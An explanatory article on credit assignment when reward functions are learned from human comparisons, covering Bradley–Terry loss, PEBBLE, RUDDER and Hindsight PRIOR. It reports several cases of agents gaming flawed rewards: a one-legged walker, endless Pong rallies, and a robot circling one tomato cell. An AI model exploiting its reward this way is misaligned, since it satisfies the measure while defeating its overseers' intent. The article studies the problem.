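# Credit assignment in learning reward functions from human preferences

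## How a reward function is learned from comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a program that controls a robot, using a reward function learned from comparisons between behaviours. A person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the better one. A neural network learns from many such choices to give each moment of behaviour a reward, so that the preferred clips score higher. The agent then learns to collect as much of that reward as it can. Credit assignment here means deciding how much each moment of a clip contributed to the person's choice. This is hard because the person judges each clip as a whole and gives no reason.

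Reward functions are learned from comparisons because good ones are hard to write by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and it is far from clear what that formula is. A formula that looks right can also fail. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) trained a simulated two-legged walker on a standard benchmark's hand-written reward, and the agent earned top scores while walking on one leg. An agent trained on 200 human comparisons instead of the formula walked on both legs.

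### States, rewards and values

Opening a door is one of the 50 simulated tasks in *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019), a test suite for a robot arm at a table. The *state* is the situation at one time step. Meta-World describes it with 39 numbers, which give the gripper's position, how far its fingers are open, the position and orientation of the objects, the same readings from the previous time step, and the goal. The *action* is a small movement of the gripper together with a force on its fingers. The *reward* is a number for that one step. In Meta-World it runs from 0 to 10, with parts for reaching an object, grasping it and bringing it to its goal, and 10 means that the arm has solved the task. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a stretch of behaviour. (Many algorithms discount, counting later rewards for a little less.) A *policy* is the rule by which the agent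 picks an action in each state, and training changes the policy to increase the expected return.

Two further quantities, value and advantage, depend on future rewards. Suppose the gripper rests on the door handle, and from there the present policy collects another 300 points on average. The *value* of that state is 300. If the arm pulls now and follows its policy afterwards, it collects 340 on average; this is the value of the action, or Q-value. The *advantage* of pulling is the difference, 40. If letting go leads to only 180, its advantage is −120. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines advantage in general as the Q-value of an action minus the value of the state. An action can have a negative advantage even if the reward hardly changes at that step. When the arm lets go, the gripper is still next to the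 handle and the reward may hardly drop, but the action is bad because of what follows.

### From a choice to a reward

A *segment* is a short stretch of behaviour, a sequence of states and actions. Call two of them σ⁰ and σ¹, and write r̂(s, a) for the reward that the network predicts for action a in state s. The Bradley–Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, turns these predictions into a probability that the teacher prefers σ¹:

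$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^1, a_t^1) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^0, a_t^0)}$$

The sign ≻ means "preferred to", t counts the time steps, and the superscripts mark which segment a state or action belongs to. Each sum is the predicted return of one segment. Exponentiating the returns makes both values positive, and dividing by their total makes the two probabilities add up to one. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the returns, through a logistic (S-shaped) curve. A segment has a 50% chance of being preferred when the returns are equal, 73% when its return is one point higher, and 95% when it is three points higher. Christiano and colleagues compared this to chess ratings, where the gap in Elo points between two players gives the odds of a win.

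Training then means choosing r̂ so that these probabilities fit the labels. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss:

$$L(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma^0, \sigma^1, y) \in D} \Big( y(0) \log P[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1] + y(1) \log P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] \Big)$$

D is the set of labelled pairs. If the teacher chose σ¹, then y(1) is 1 and y(0) is 0; for a tie, both are one half. The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the network gave the chosen segment a 73% probability of being preferred, and 1.31 if it gave that probability to the rejected segment. Christiano and colleagues dropped pairs that the person could not compare. They also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people sometimes make mistakes even when the difference is obvious.

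This set-up is still current. *PrefO2O* (October 2026) sums per-step rewards, applies the Bradley–Terry model and minimises the cross-entropy. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) replaces the person with a model that interprets images and text, but still uses Bradley–Terry for its pairwise labels.

The model does carry assumptions about people. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, pointed to two. The reward is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action, and every step of the segment counts equally towards the judgment. To drop equal counting one needs a weight for each step, and a common source of weights is *attention*, the mechanism at the core of transformer networks. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) defines it as

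$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

For each input, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query (a row of Q), a key (a row of K) and a value (a row of V, unrelated to the value of a state). It scores a query against every key by multiplying matching entries and adding the products, then divides each score by the square root of d_k, the number of entries in a key, to keep the scores moderate. The softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. If the inputs are the steps of a door-opening segment and the step where the fingers close has an attention weight of 0.3, that step has 30% of the total weight for that output, though a person may have given it a different importance.

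### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues set up the loop that connects the agent, the reward network and the teacher. Four years later, PEBBLE introduced the version that much subsequent work on simulated robots extends. The loop runs as follows.

1. The agent acts, and the program stores every step in a *replay buffer*, a memory of past experience. An untrained arm only twitches beside the door, so early clips would give the teacher little to choose between. PEBBLE therefore begins with a phase of exploration without labels, 10,000 steps in the main experiments, in which the agent earns an internal reward for reaching states far from their nearest neighbours in the buffer.

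2. The program picks pairs of segments. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of segments, so a teacher can label only a small share. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward networks side by side and picked the pairs on which their predictions differed most. PEBBLE by default picks pairs whose predicted probability is close to 50%.

3. The teacher labels the pairs. In the 2017 experiments the clips lasted one to two seconds, and hired raters needed three to five seconds for an answer.

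4. The program refits the reward network to the labels collected so far by lowering the cross-entropy loss.

5. It relabels the replay buffer, which means that it recomputes the reward of every stored step with the new network. Otherwise the agent would learn from a mixture of current and outdated rewards.

6. The policy trains on the relabelled experience. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns Q-values from stored steps and shifts the policy towards actions that score well. Then the loop starts again.

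The fifth step is the main technical difference between the two systems. Christiano and colleagues used algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, which cope better with a changing reward but need far more experience. With 700 human labels, their agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks. Lee and colleagues reported that PEBBLE, with 1,400 labels from a program, equalled soft actor-critic trained on the true reward in three locomotion tasks. Their modernised version of the 2017 method, even with up to 2,100 labels, fell short of the same algorithm trained on the true reward. PEBBLE's gain came from more varied clips and from reusing experience. It used the same loss as the earlier method, so the labels gave no more information about which moment of a clip had mattered.

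Labeling also has to continue while the policy changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected labels only at the start of training, the reward network captured only part of the goal. One agent playing the video game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

Comparing segments worked better than comparing single steps in both studies, although single steps might avoid the credit problem. In 2017, single frames required many more comparisons for the same result; longer clips gave the network more information per clip, though less per frame. In PEBBLE's test on a four-legged robot, longer segments again beat step-by-step feedback. This is probably because segments give the teacher context. A still image of a gripper near a handle does not show whether the arm is about to grasp it or has just lost it. Segments make the judgment easier for the teacher,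 but the judgment applies to the whole segment rather than to any one step.

### Simulated teachers and the usual test suites

Most experiments in this field replace people with a *simulated teacher*, a program that labels each pair using a known reward function that the agent never sees. This function serves as the *target reward*, the one that the teacher judges by and that the learned reward should match. A simulated teacher answers immediately, and it lets researchers measure the trained agent's performance on the target reward itself, which is unknown when the teacher is a real person.

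The simplest simulated teacher adds up the hidden reward over each segment and always prefers the larger sum. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, considered this unrealistic and added flaws one at a time:

| Simulated teacher | How it labels |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always prefers the segment with the higher return |
| Noisy | Draws its answer from the Bradley–Terry probability |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
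| Short-sighted | Counts each step for a tenth less than the one after it |
| Skipping | Discards a pair if neither segment reaches a minimum return |
| Tying | Calls two segments equal if their returns are close |

PEBBLE and the updated 2017 method did fairly well with correct labels but often poorly with noisy or mistaken ones. On the four-legged robot, the teachers that skipped comparisons or declared ties were more useful than the perfect one. Even the flawed teachers start from a sum of per-step rewards, so the central assumption of the Bradley–Terry model is true, or nearly true, by construction. Success with these teachers is therefore not evidence that people judge this way.

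The hidden rewards usually come from two suites. In Meta-World, one of them, the standard measure is the success rate, the share of attempts in which the arm completes the task. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-World+* that a new set of rewards had at some point overwritten the original one, and that published comparisons had mixed the two. In the pick-and-place task, the old reward peaked at around 1,200 per step and the new one at 10. One algorithm for learning ten tasks at once succeeded in 26% of attempts under the old rewards and 74% under the new. With a simulated teacher, the choice of version also affects the labels, since the same function produces them.

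The other suite tests movement. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) keeps nearly all rewards between 0 and 1 per step and fixes episodes (complete attempts) at 1,000 steps, so returns run from 0 to 1,000. The cheetah, a two-legged running figure, earns its forward speed divided by ten, up to a speed of ten metres per second. The walker earns reward for an upright torso, for height and, when it has to walk or run, for forward speed. The quadruped, a four-legged robot, is a harder case, with 78 numbers in its state and 12 in its action. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) still tests on all three. To compare tasks, researchers often divide an agent's return by that of an agent trained directly on the hidden reward.

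### Credit assignment before and after the learned reward

Marvin Minsky described the credit assignment problem in 1961. A success follows from many decisions, and the learner has to divide the credit among them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this is difficult because rewards are delayed. Suppose the arm receives a single reward after 200 steps, when the door is open. The grasp at step 80 led to the success and a wobble at step 30 did not, but the reward does not distinguish between them. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) proved in *RUDDER* that for temporal-difference learning, which updates each estimate from the next one, the number of updates needed to correct an error grows exponentially with the length of the delay. They proposed return redistribution, which divides the return among the steps that contributed to it.

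In preference-based learning, the policy doesn't have to wait for a reward, because the reward network outputs one at every step. In *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Metcalf (2024) located the delay in the label, which arrives once at the end of a segment and applies to all of its steps. The reward network has to divide the credit among those steps, and the loss gives it little help. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) explain in *PAWS* that training constrains only the sum of the rewards over a segment, which many different per-step rewards can share, while the policy later queries the network one step at a time.

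Mistakes in credit assignment are also harder to correct when the reward is learned. An ordinary agent that credits the wrong action learns slowly, but the environment keeps providing the true reward, so the agent can correct the error with enough experience. If a reward network credits the wrong moment of a door-opening clip, such as the gripper's approach when the teacher cared about the pull, the policy is trained to maximize that mistaken reward, and only further comparisons can correct it.

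## Why one comparison does not settle the reward of each state

When a teacher prefers one segment to another, the cross-entropy loss pushes up the predicted reward of every step in the preferred segment equally hard. Write R̂(σ) for the predicted return of a segment and P for the probability that the network gave to the teacher's choice. If the teacher chose σ¹, the loss on the pair is −log P, and P depends on the rewards only through the difference R̂(σ¹) − R̂(σ⁰). The derivatives with respect to the reward of a single step are

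$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat r(s_t^1, a_t^1)} = -(1-P), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat r(s_t^0, a_t^0)} = 1-P$$

The time step t does not appear on the right-hand sides, so every step in a segment gets the same push, whatever the arm did then. The size of the push depends on how far off the prediction for the pair was. Early in training P is about 0.5, so each step of the preferred segment gets an upward push of 0.5 and each step of the rejected one gets an equal downward push. Once P has reached 0.881, the push is 0.119. If the same state and action occur in both segments, the two pushes cancel.

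A neural network computes all rewards from shared parameters, so an update moves the rewards of similar steps together and may move some rewards further than others. These differences come from the network's design and the other data, not from the label on this pair.

### The door example

Suppose a teacher compares two four-step segments from a door-opening task. In the preferred segment, the arm approaches, grasps, pulls and idles. In the rejected one, it approaches, misses the handle and idles twice. The target reward is 2 for the pull and 0 for everything else, so the returns are 2 and 0. An alternative reward gives 0.5 for approaching, grasping, pulling or idling, and −1.5 for missing. The preferred segment again has a return of 2, and the rejected one has 0.5 − 1.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 0. Under both rewards, the teacher's choice has probability 0.881 and the loss is 0.127. The loss also has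 the same gradient with respect to each step's reward, so nothing in this comparison would move training from the alternative towards the target. But the alternative gives the same reward for pulling as for idling, so the agent has no reason to pull.

Gradient descent on this one pair would probably produce neither of these rewards. If each kind of step had its own reward, starting at zero, the reward for the approach would stay at zero because the approach occurs once in each segment. The rewards for grasping and pulling would rise together, while those for missing and idling would fall together. When the returns differ by 2, the grasp and the pull have rewards of 0.5 each, and the miss and the idle step have rewards of −0.5 each. This third reward has the same loss and gives the grasp as much credit as the pull.

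Further comparisons can distinguish such candidates. The table shows the probability, under each reward, that the teacher prefers the segment "approach, grasp, pull, idle" to each of three others. The last column is for a reward that assigns 2 to the grasp and 0 to everything else.

| Compared with | Target | Rival | Grasp only |
|---|---|---|---|
| approach, miss, idle, idle | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
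| idle, idle, idle, idle | 0.881 | 0.5 | 0.881 |
| approach, grasp, idle, idle | 0.881 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Four idle steps earn 2 under the rival, so it makes the two segments in the second pair equally likely to be preferred. If the teacher prefers the segment with the pull, the loss on that pair is 0.127 for the target and 0.693 for the rival. The grasp-only reward still fits, and distinguishing it from the target requires a clip in which the arm grasps but does not pull. In that last pair, the rewards for every step except the third cancel, so the teacher in effect compares a pull with an idle step. One answer is weak evidence, since a teacher who follows the Bradley–Terry model would choose the segment without the pull 12% of the time.

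### The case for leaving the loss alone

The last row of the table is also the best argument for the standard method. Segments that share most of their steps isolate the effect of the steps that differ. A large, varied data set contains many such segments, so the network can learn which steps mattered without labels for individual steps.

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) describes a segment by how often each pair of state and action occurs in it. The return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by an unknown reward, so finding the rewards is a regression problem. In the same way, a shopper with enough receipts could work out the price of every item, even if the receipts listed only the items bought and the total. Du and colleagues divided each episode into equal segments and gave the agent feedback at the end of each one. When the feedback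 was the sum of the rewards, more segments per episode hardly helped. The smallest achievable loss of return, added up over all episodes, did not depend on the number of segments. A learner who sees enough different sums therefore loses little information when rewards are summed.

In a real task almost no state occurs twice, so the network has to generalise. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) generated 100 small delivery tasks on a grid and learned each task's reward from comparisons of three-step segments. The learned reward was a weighted sum of features, so a segment from one corner of the grid also carried information about the other corners. Learning from summed rewards led to a near-optimal policy in 41 of the tasks with 3 comparisons, in 80 with 100 comparisons, and in 91 with 3,000. The conditions were favourable,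 because the segments were very short and a program produced the labels by the same summed-reward rule that the learner assumed.

This trend has a mathematical counterpart. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, bound the error of a Bradley–Terry reward estimated from features summed over a whole sequence. The part of the error due to limited comparisons vanishes as the number of comparisons grows. Their bound also has a term for regularisation, an extra constraint on the estimate, which they need when the features in the data hardly vary independently of each other. If every clip with a grasp also contains a pull, more clips of the same kind will not separate the two, and the regularisation determines how the credit is divided between them.

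The training loop can supply some of the missing variety. An agent trained on the rival reward would soon stand still, and its motionless clips would enter the replay buffer. The program could then pair one of them with an earlier clip of an opening door, and the teacher's answer would provide evidence against the rival reward. The agent's behavior can therefore lead to the correction of a credit error, if the teacher is still answering questions by then. This requires additional labels and a period of training on a wrong reward.

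### What unlimited data leaves open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which rewards would be consistent with infinitely many labels. In their result most favourable to the standard loss, the labels determine the reward of every transition that can occur, provided that the teacher's choices follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities exactly and the comparisons include segments of every length.

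The noise is useful because the frequency of a choice reveals the size of the difference between two returns. A teacher who chooses one segment 88% of the time must see a gap of 2. Noise-free labels would reveal only the order of the returns, which is not enough to judge a gamble. Allowing segments of any length makes it possible to compare a single step with an empty segment, whose return is zero by definition. This comparison fixes the absolute level of the reward, but it is hard to imagine asking a person to make it.

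Comparisons between segments of equal length do not determine the absolute level of the rewards. Adding a constant c to every reward adds c times the length to both returns, so their difference does not change. In the door example, adding 1 to every reward would change no entry in the table. If all episodes have the same length, as in the DeepMind Control Suite, this is harmless, because every policy's return shifts by the same amount. It can do serious harm when an episode ends at the goal. Knox and colleagues give the example of a grid task with a reward of −1 per step, which makes the agent hurry to the goal. If 2 is added to every reward, the agent earns 1 per step and does best by never reaching the goal. Both reward functions fit any set of equal-length comparisons equally well.

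As a stopgap, Knox and colleagues fix the reward after the end of an episode at zero and include segments in which the episode ends early. When they left such segments out, learning from summed rewards did much worse with both simulated and human labels. They consider this remedy imperfect, since a person may think that a robot that has finished can go and do something else of value. Other systems set the constant as a side effect of technical choices. Christiano and colleagues normalise the predicted rewards, and PEBBLE passes them through a function with a limited range. Knox and colleagues object that these choices also contain assumptions about the task, which the papers do not discuss.

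Comparisons of complete episodes leave another freedom, known as potential shaping. It assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and changes the reward of a move from s to s′ by

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor, a number just below one. Leave discounting aside and let Φ be 1 while the gripper holds the handle of the closed door and 0 otherwise. The grasp then gains 1. The pull, which opens the door, loses 1 and drops from 2 to 1, and letting go costs 1. Half of the credit has moved from the pull to the grasp, but a complete episode has the same return as before. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of complete episodes cannot detect such shifts if Φ is equal in all starting states. They also do no damage, because potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal. A learned reward can thus assign credit quite differently from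 the target and still train the right behaviour. The rival reward is another matter, because it pays for standing still and never takes the payment back.

These results assume infinite data. Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens when segments have a minimum and a maximum length, and how much one can learn from a data set of realistic size. Both questions apply to every experiment with human teachers.

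### How long a segment should be

Shorter segments leave less room for misplaced credit, and comparing single steps removes the need to divide credit within a segment. But shorter segments also give the teacher less of the context they need and can hide how rewards add up. Suppose a robot can finish a task with one direct step whose reward is −2 or with a detour of two steps. The detour is better if each of its steps has a reward of −0.5 and worse if each has a reward of −1.5. A noise-free teacher who compares single steps gives the same labels in both cases, because each detour step has a higher reward than the direct step. Knox and colleagues use this construction to show that, for any fixed segment length, there is a task in which noise-free labels based on total reward do not determine the best policy. They also prove that labels based on regret avoid this problem. They suspect a trade-off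 in practice, because longer segments make credit harder to assign but give the teacher more varied and complex combinations of events to compare.

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, put a similar trade-off into a formula. They assume that a teacher judges a segment by its rewards plus a guess at what the agent will collect afterwards. The error in the estimated value of the agent's policy is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than

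$$\frac{\sqrt{(L/N)\,\ln(2/\delta)}}{1-\gamma} \;+\; \nu\,\gamma^{L-1}$$

Here L is the length of a segment, N is the number of steps the teacher watches in each round, and ν is the largest possible error in the teacher's guess. Longer segments increase the first term because the same viewing time yields fewer segments. They reduce the second because the teacher's guess is about a later, more heavily discounted future. With γ = 0.99, going from 1 step to 50 multiplies the first term by seven and cuts the second by 39%. A larger N allows longer segments, and in simulations by Assmus and colleagues the best length did grow with N. However, their method trains no reward network, so the formula accounts for the quality of the judgments and the number of segments but not for how credit is divided within a segment.

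The strongest theoretical argument against very long segments comes from the yes-or-no format of the label. Du and colleagues also studied an agent that receives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each segment, with probabilities given by the logistic curve. Their bound on the lost return contains the factor exp(H·r_max/2m), where H is the length of the episode, r_max the largest possible reward and m the number of segments. For 100 steps and rewards of at most 0.1, the factor is 148 with one label per episode and 2.7 with five. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth in the worst case.

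Ratings of single segments and comparisons between two segments both pass through a logistic curve that is nearly flat at its ends. If two returns differ by 5, a Bradley–Terry teacher prefers the better segment 99.3% of the time, and if they differ by 10, practically always. The labels then no longer show the size of the difference, which the regression needs. Together with the result on numerical sums, this indicates that long segments lose information mainly because the teacher's answer compresses the return into one bit.

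Segments of medium length are also easier for people to rate. Du and colleagues argue that people can rate a stretch of driving, such as an intersection or a parking manoeuvre, more easily than a single movement of the wheel or an entire trip.

### Whole episodes and the repair of a written reward

Some experimenters deliberately collect preferences over long segments. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) learn a correction to add to a hand-written reward function that is wrong in places. In each round they train a policy on the current reward, let a simulated teacher compare its episodes with those of a reference policy, and refit the correction. They tested this on pandemic lockdown rules, insulin doses, highway traffic and a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. Each label covered 1,920 steps,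 a third of an episode, in the insulin task, and an entire episode of 100 to 300 steps in the other three.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues concede that shorter segments would avoid the credit problems their labels create. They suspect that these problems caused the noise in their results, but they did not measure the effect. They still used long segments because, following Knox and colleagues, they hold that people do not judge short segments by summed reward, so a simulated teacher that does so would produce unrealistic labels. Models of human judgment largely agree on complete episodes that begin and end in the same state. Longer segments therefore make the simulated teacher more realistic, but each label is then hard to divide among hundreds of steps.

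The tomato task gives an example of this kind of credit error. Its target reward counts only the first visit to each tomato. For comparison, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained the standard method, which learns a reward from scratch. After 1,800 comparisons, including many in which the better episode had more visits to tomato cells, the learned reward gave credit for every entry into such a cell. The policy then circled in a single tomato cell. The learned reward agreed with the labels but was wrong about which visits counted, so the amount of data alone did not help. The method's performance rose and fell from one round to the next, which fits the idea that the loop keeps correcting old errors and introducing new ones.

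The same ambiguity arises when repairing a written reward. When the current reward ranks a pair wrongly, the correction can raise the reward of the better episode or lower that of the worse one, and the plain loss does both. In early rounds the teacher mostly preferred the reference policy's episodes, so the plain loss raised the reward of whatever that policy did. In the tomato task, the new policy copied the reference policy and left the remaining tomatoes alone. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore added two penalties. One discourages corrections to pairs that the written reward already ranks correctly, and the other discourages corrections to the preferred episode of a misranked pair. Both rest on the assumption that a flawed written reward usually gives too much reward to something. The method matched or beat every alternative in all four tasks with the penalties, but it was less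 stable and got less reward without them.

This is good evidence that an assumption about where the error lies can replace many labels. However, the penalties apply to the summed correction of an episode, so they steer the correction towards one of the two episodes but leave the network to divide it among the steps. The labels also have to be fairly reliable. In the tomato task, slightly noisier labels made no difference, but performance dropped when the noise was strong enough that a pair the teacher had labelled correctly 90% of the time was labelled correctly only 75% of the time.

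### From segments to single steps

An error inside a segment would hardly matter if the learned reward were only used to rank similar segments. But policy training uses it to find which action at each step leads to more reward, and this depends on the rewards of individual steps, which the labels never constrained. Taranovic and colleagues call this mismatch between how the reward is learned and how it is used a distribution shift.

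The policy also changes which states occur. Suppose the arm misses the handle in one attempt out of five. Under the rival reward, trying to grasp then earns 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.1 on average, while standing still earns 0.5. An agent that maximises this reward learns not to reach for the door, although the reward ranks the labelled pair correctly. It stands idle for long stretches, which the first comparison did not contain. More generally, an agent that searches for high reward tends to find states where the network overestimates the reward, and labels are likely to be scarce there.

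Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues observed something similar with a reward that had seemed sound. They trained new policies on the repaired rewards from different random starting points, and in the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks these policies came close to the optimum. But when they trained on the insulin task for much longer than they had during the repair, the policy got worse again, even though the reward function had not changed.

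## Estimating state importance with a world model

Hindsight PRIOR (from "prior on reward"; Verma and Metcalf, 2024) estimates which moments of a segment mattered by training a *world model* instead of collecting more comparisons. The world model is a network that predicts the next state from the states and actions so far. Its attention weights serve as estimates of *state importance*, meaning how much each state and action counts within its segment. The reward network then learns to divide a segment's predicted return in proportion to these weights. The idea of dividing up a return comes from earlier work on ordinary reinforcement learning with delayed rewards.

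### Dividing a delayed reward

Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduce RUDDER with the example of someone who repairs and sells watches. The repairer has to decide which brands are profitable to repair, but the delivery cost comes later and varies with things like the weather. If the repairer knew a brand's average delivery cost, they could add it to the bill at the time of the repair, then average past bills to see whether repairing that brand is profitable. Return redistribution similarly moves rewards to the steps that made them likely, so that ideally the expected future reward after each step is zero.

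RUDDER finds these steps with a recurrent network, which reads an episode step by step and keeps a memory. After every step the network predicts the return of the whole episode. Write Ĝ_t for the prediction after step t, and set Ĝ_0 to zero. The redistributed reward is the change in the prediction:

$$\tilde r_t = \hat G_t - \hat G_{t-1}$$

Suppose the arm receives 1 at the end of an episode if the door is open and 0 otherwise. In a successful attempt, the predictions after approaching, grasping, pulling and idling might be 0.3, 0.7, 1 and 1. The four steps receive credit of 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 and 0, which add up to 1. In a failed attempt, the gripper slips off after the grasp, and the predictions are 0.3, 0.7, 0.1 and 0. The steps receive 0.3, 0.4, −0.6 and −0.1, which add up to 0. The grasp still gets credit in the failed attempt, and the slip gets most of the blame.

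Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that redistributing rewards does not change which policy is best if the new rewards of every episode add up to its original return, because every policy then keeps the same expected return. A poor division of the return only slows learning. In RUDDER, the changes in prediction add up to the last prediction, which may differ from the actual return, so the algorithm adds the difference as an extra reward at the end. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) uses potential shaping in the same way to train an agent on conversations, giving the last turn the final reward minus the credit already assigned.

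The guarantee assumes that rewards are not discounted. With a discount factor of 0.99, moving a reward of 1 from step 200 to step 80 raises its discounted value at the start of the episode from 0.13 to 0.45, and this can change which policy is best. The guarantee also assumes that the environment supplies a fixed return for each episode, which the method only divides up.

The redistributed reward doesn't have to be Markovian, so it can depend on earlier steps. A grasp that raises the prediction from 0.3 to 0.7 earns 0.4, but the same grasp after a better approach might raise it only from 0.6 to 0.7 and earn 0.1. Ideally, each step receives its Q-value minus the previous step's Q-value. The learner can then estimate how good an action is by averaging the immediate rewards for that action.

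The benefit of redistributing reward depends on how long the reward is delayed. When Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to a standard algorithm on 52 Atari video games, the agent learned faster in 32 and finished with a higher score in 29. The clearest gains came in games with long delays. They warn that redistribution can introduce spurious rewards and may not help when rewards arrive promptly. Selvakumar (2026), in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, returned to the watch example with a task in which the first decision determines the return 50 steps later. RUDDER needed an average of 3,327 episodes over 20 runs, compared with 1,532 for a method that tests statistically which parts of the state the agent's actions control. This test is practical here because the state has only a few components. *RREDCoT* (2026) applies RUDDER's ideal division to segments of a language model's written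 reasoning.

A difficulty in RUDDER's design also matters for world models. If the last state shows that the door is open, a network can predict the return from that state alone, without using the pull that opened the door. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away". To address it, they feed the network the differences between consecutive states. The door's angle changes during the pull, so the network has to detect the pull when it happens.

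### Learning single rewards from a total

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, came closer to preference learning. They trained a reward network whose outputs for single steps should add up to an episode's known return R_ep:

$$L_{RD} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(R_{ep} - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat r(s_t, a_t)\Big)^2\Big]$$

Like the Bradley–Terry loss, this constrains only a sum of rewards. Ren and colleagues call the problem ill-posed because there are far fewer returns than steps. A network can fit every return and still be of little use for training a policy.

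Their method picks K of the T steps at random, adds up the predicted rewards of those steps and multiplies the result by T/K to estimate the full sum. The purpose was to save computation, but they prove that it also changes the objective. On average, the loss equals L_RD plus a penalty on how much the rewards vary within an episode:

$$T^2 \cdot \mathrm{Var}\big[\hat r(s_t,a_t)\big] \cdot \frac{1}{K}\Big(1 - \frac{K-1}{T-1}\Big)$$

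If K is 1, the best solution gives each state and action the average return per step of the episodes that contain it, which amounts to splitting each episode's return evenly among its steps. If K equals T, the penalty disappears. Ren and colleagues used K = 64 with T = 1,000, which makes the last factor 0.015, compared with 1 when K is 1.

Ren and colleagues tested the method on simulated walking and running tasks in which the whole reward arrives at the end of the episode. In most of these tasks, the agent learned faster with the penalty. The assumption that rewards are evenly spread thus made up for information missing from the totals. This assumption is reasonable for running, where every stride contributes, but poor for opening a door. Ren and colleagues also suggested applying the method to preference learning, and Hindsight PRIOR can be understood as a version of this idea that uses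 attention weights instead of an even split.

### The first version, with symbols

Verma and Metcalf (2022), in *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, first tried the approach in a grid world. They defined important states as those that the agent visits often, and argued that a predictive network's attention to a state reflects how often it occurs together with the predicted one. A small transformer with a single attention layer predicted the last state of a segment from the earlier ones, which gave every earlier state a weight w_t. An extra loss pulled the rewards towards these weights:

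$$L_r = D_{KL}\big(w \,\|\, \mathrm{softmax}(\hat r)\big) = \sum_t w_t \log \frac{w_t}{\mathrm{softmax}(\hat r)_t}$$

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they move apart. The softmax depends only on the differences between rewards, so adding the same amount to every reward leaves the loss unchanged. For example, if the approach, the grasp, the pull and the idle step have weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, equal rewards give a loss of 0.30, whether they are all 0, all 0.5 or all 1.5. When the loss is zero, the reward for the pull is higher than the reward for the idle step by the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.1, or about 1.8.

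This loss always gives the highest reward to the most important step, even if that step was a blunder. Verma and Metcalf were concerned about a related case, in which the teacher prefers a segment only because something went wrong in the other. They therefore trained a separate transformer to predict the teacher's choice from both segments. The gradient of its output with respect to a step measures how much the step affected the prediction. They forced these gradients to be negative throughout the rejected segment and used another divergence term to pull the rewards towards the resulting pattern.

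The symbols in the title are eight true-or-false facts about the agent's position, such as whether it is at the top edge. Both transformers used these facts instead of the raw observations. The task was to reach the lower right corner of an 8-by-8 grid, and a simulated teacher compared eight-step segments. Forty comparisons were enough to recover the structure of the reward and reach the goal, while PEBBLE needed 96. Neither method succeeded with segments of three or five steps. Without the symbols, the agent still reached the goal, but the learned reward resembled the target less. This evidence is limited because the grid is tiny and one of the eight facts is true only at the goal.

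### How Hindsight PRIOR works

In the 2024 version, Verma and Metcalf dropped the symbols and the network that predicts the teacher's choice. They kept the world model, enlarged it and changed the loss. They hypothesize that guiding the reward by state importance brings it closer to the target reward and reduces the number of comparisons needed. They also hypothesize that the important states are those that, in hindsight, predict how the segment went.

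Verma and Metcalf base their argument for the second hypothesis on the claim that people evaluating a behaviour attend only to the parts they need to judge it. They assume that these parts summarise the behaviour, and that a summary consists of the states from which one could predict the rest. A network that predicts well should then rely on similar states, and its attention weights should approximate the viewer's attention. To support the claim about human attention, they cite two works on visual attention in general and one on a machine-learning algorithm. None of these is about people comparing clips of robots, and the later steps of the argument are assumptions. Verma and Metcalf acknowledge as a limitation that a state may matter to the world model but not to a given person.

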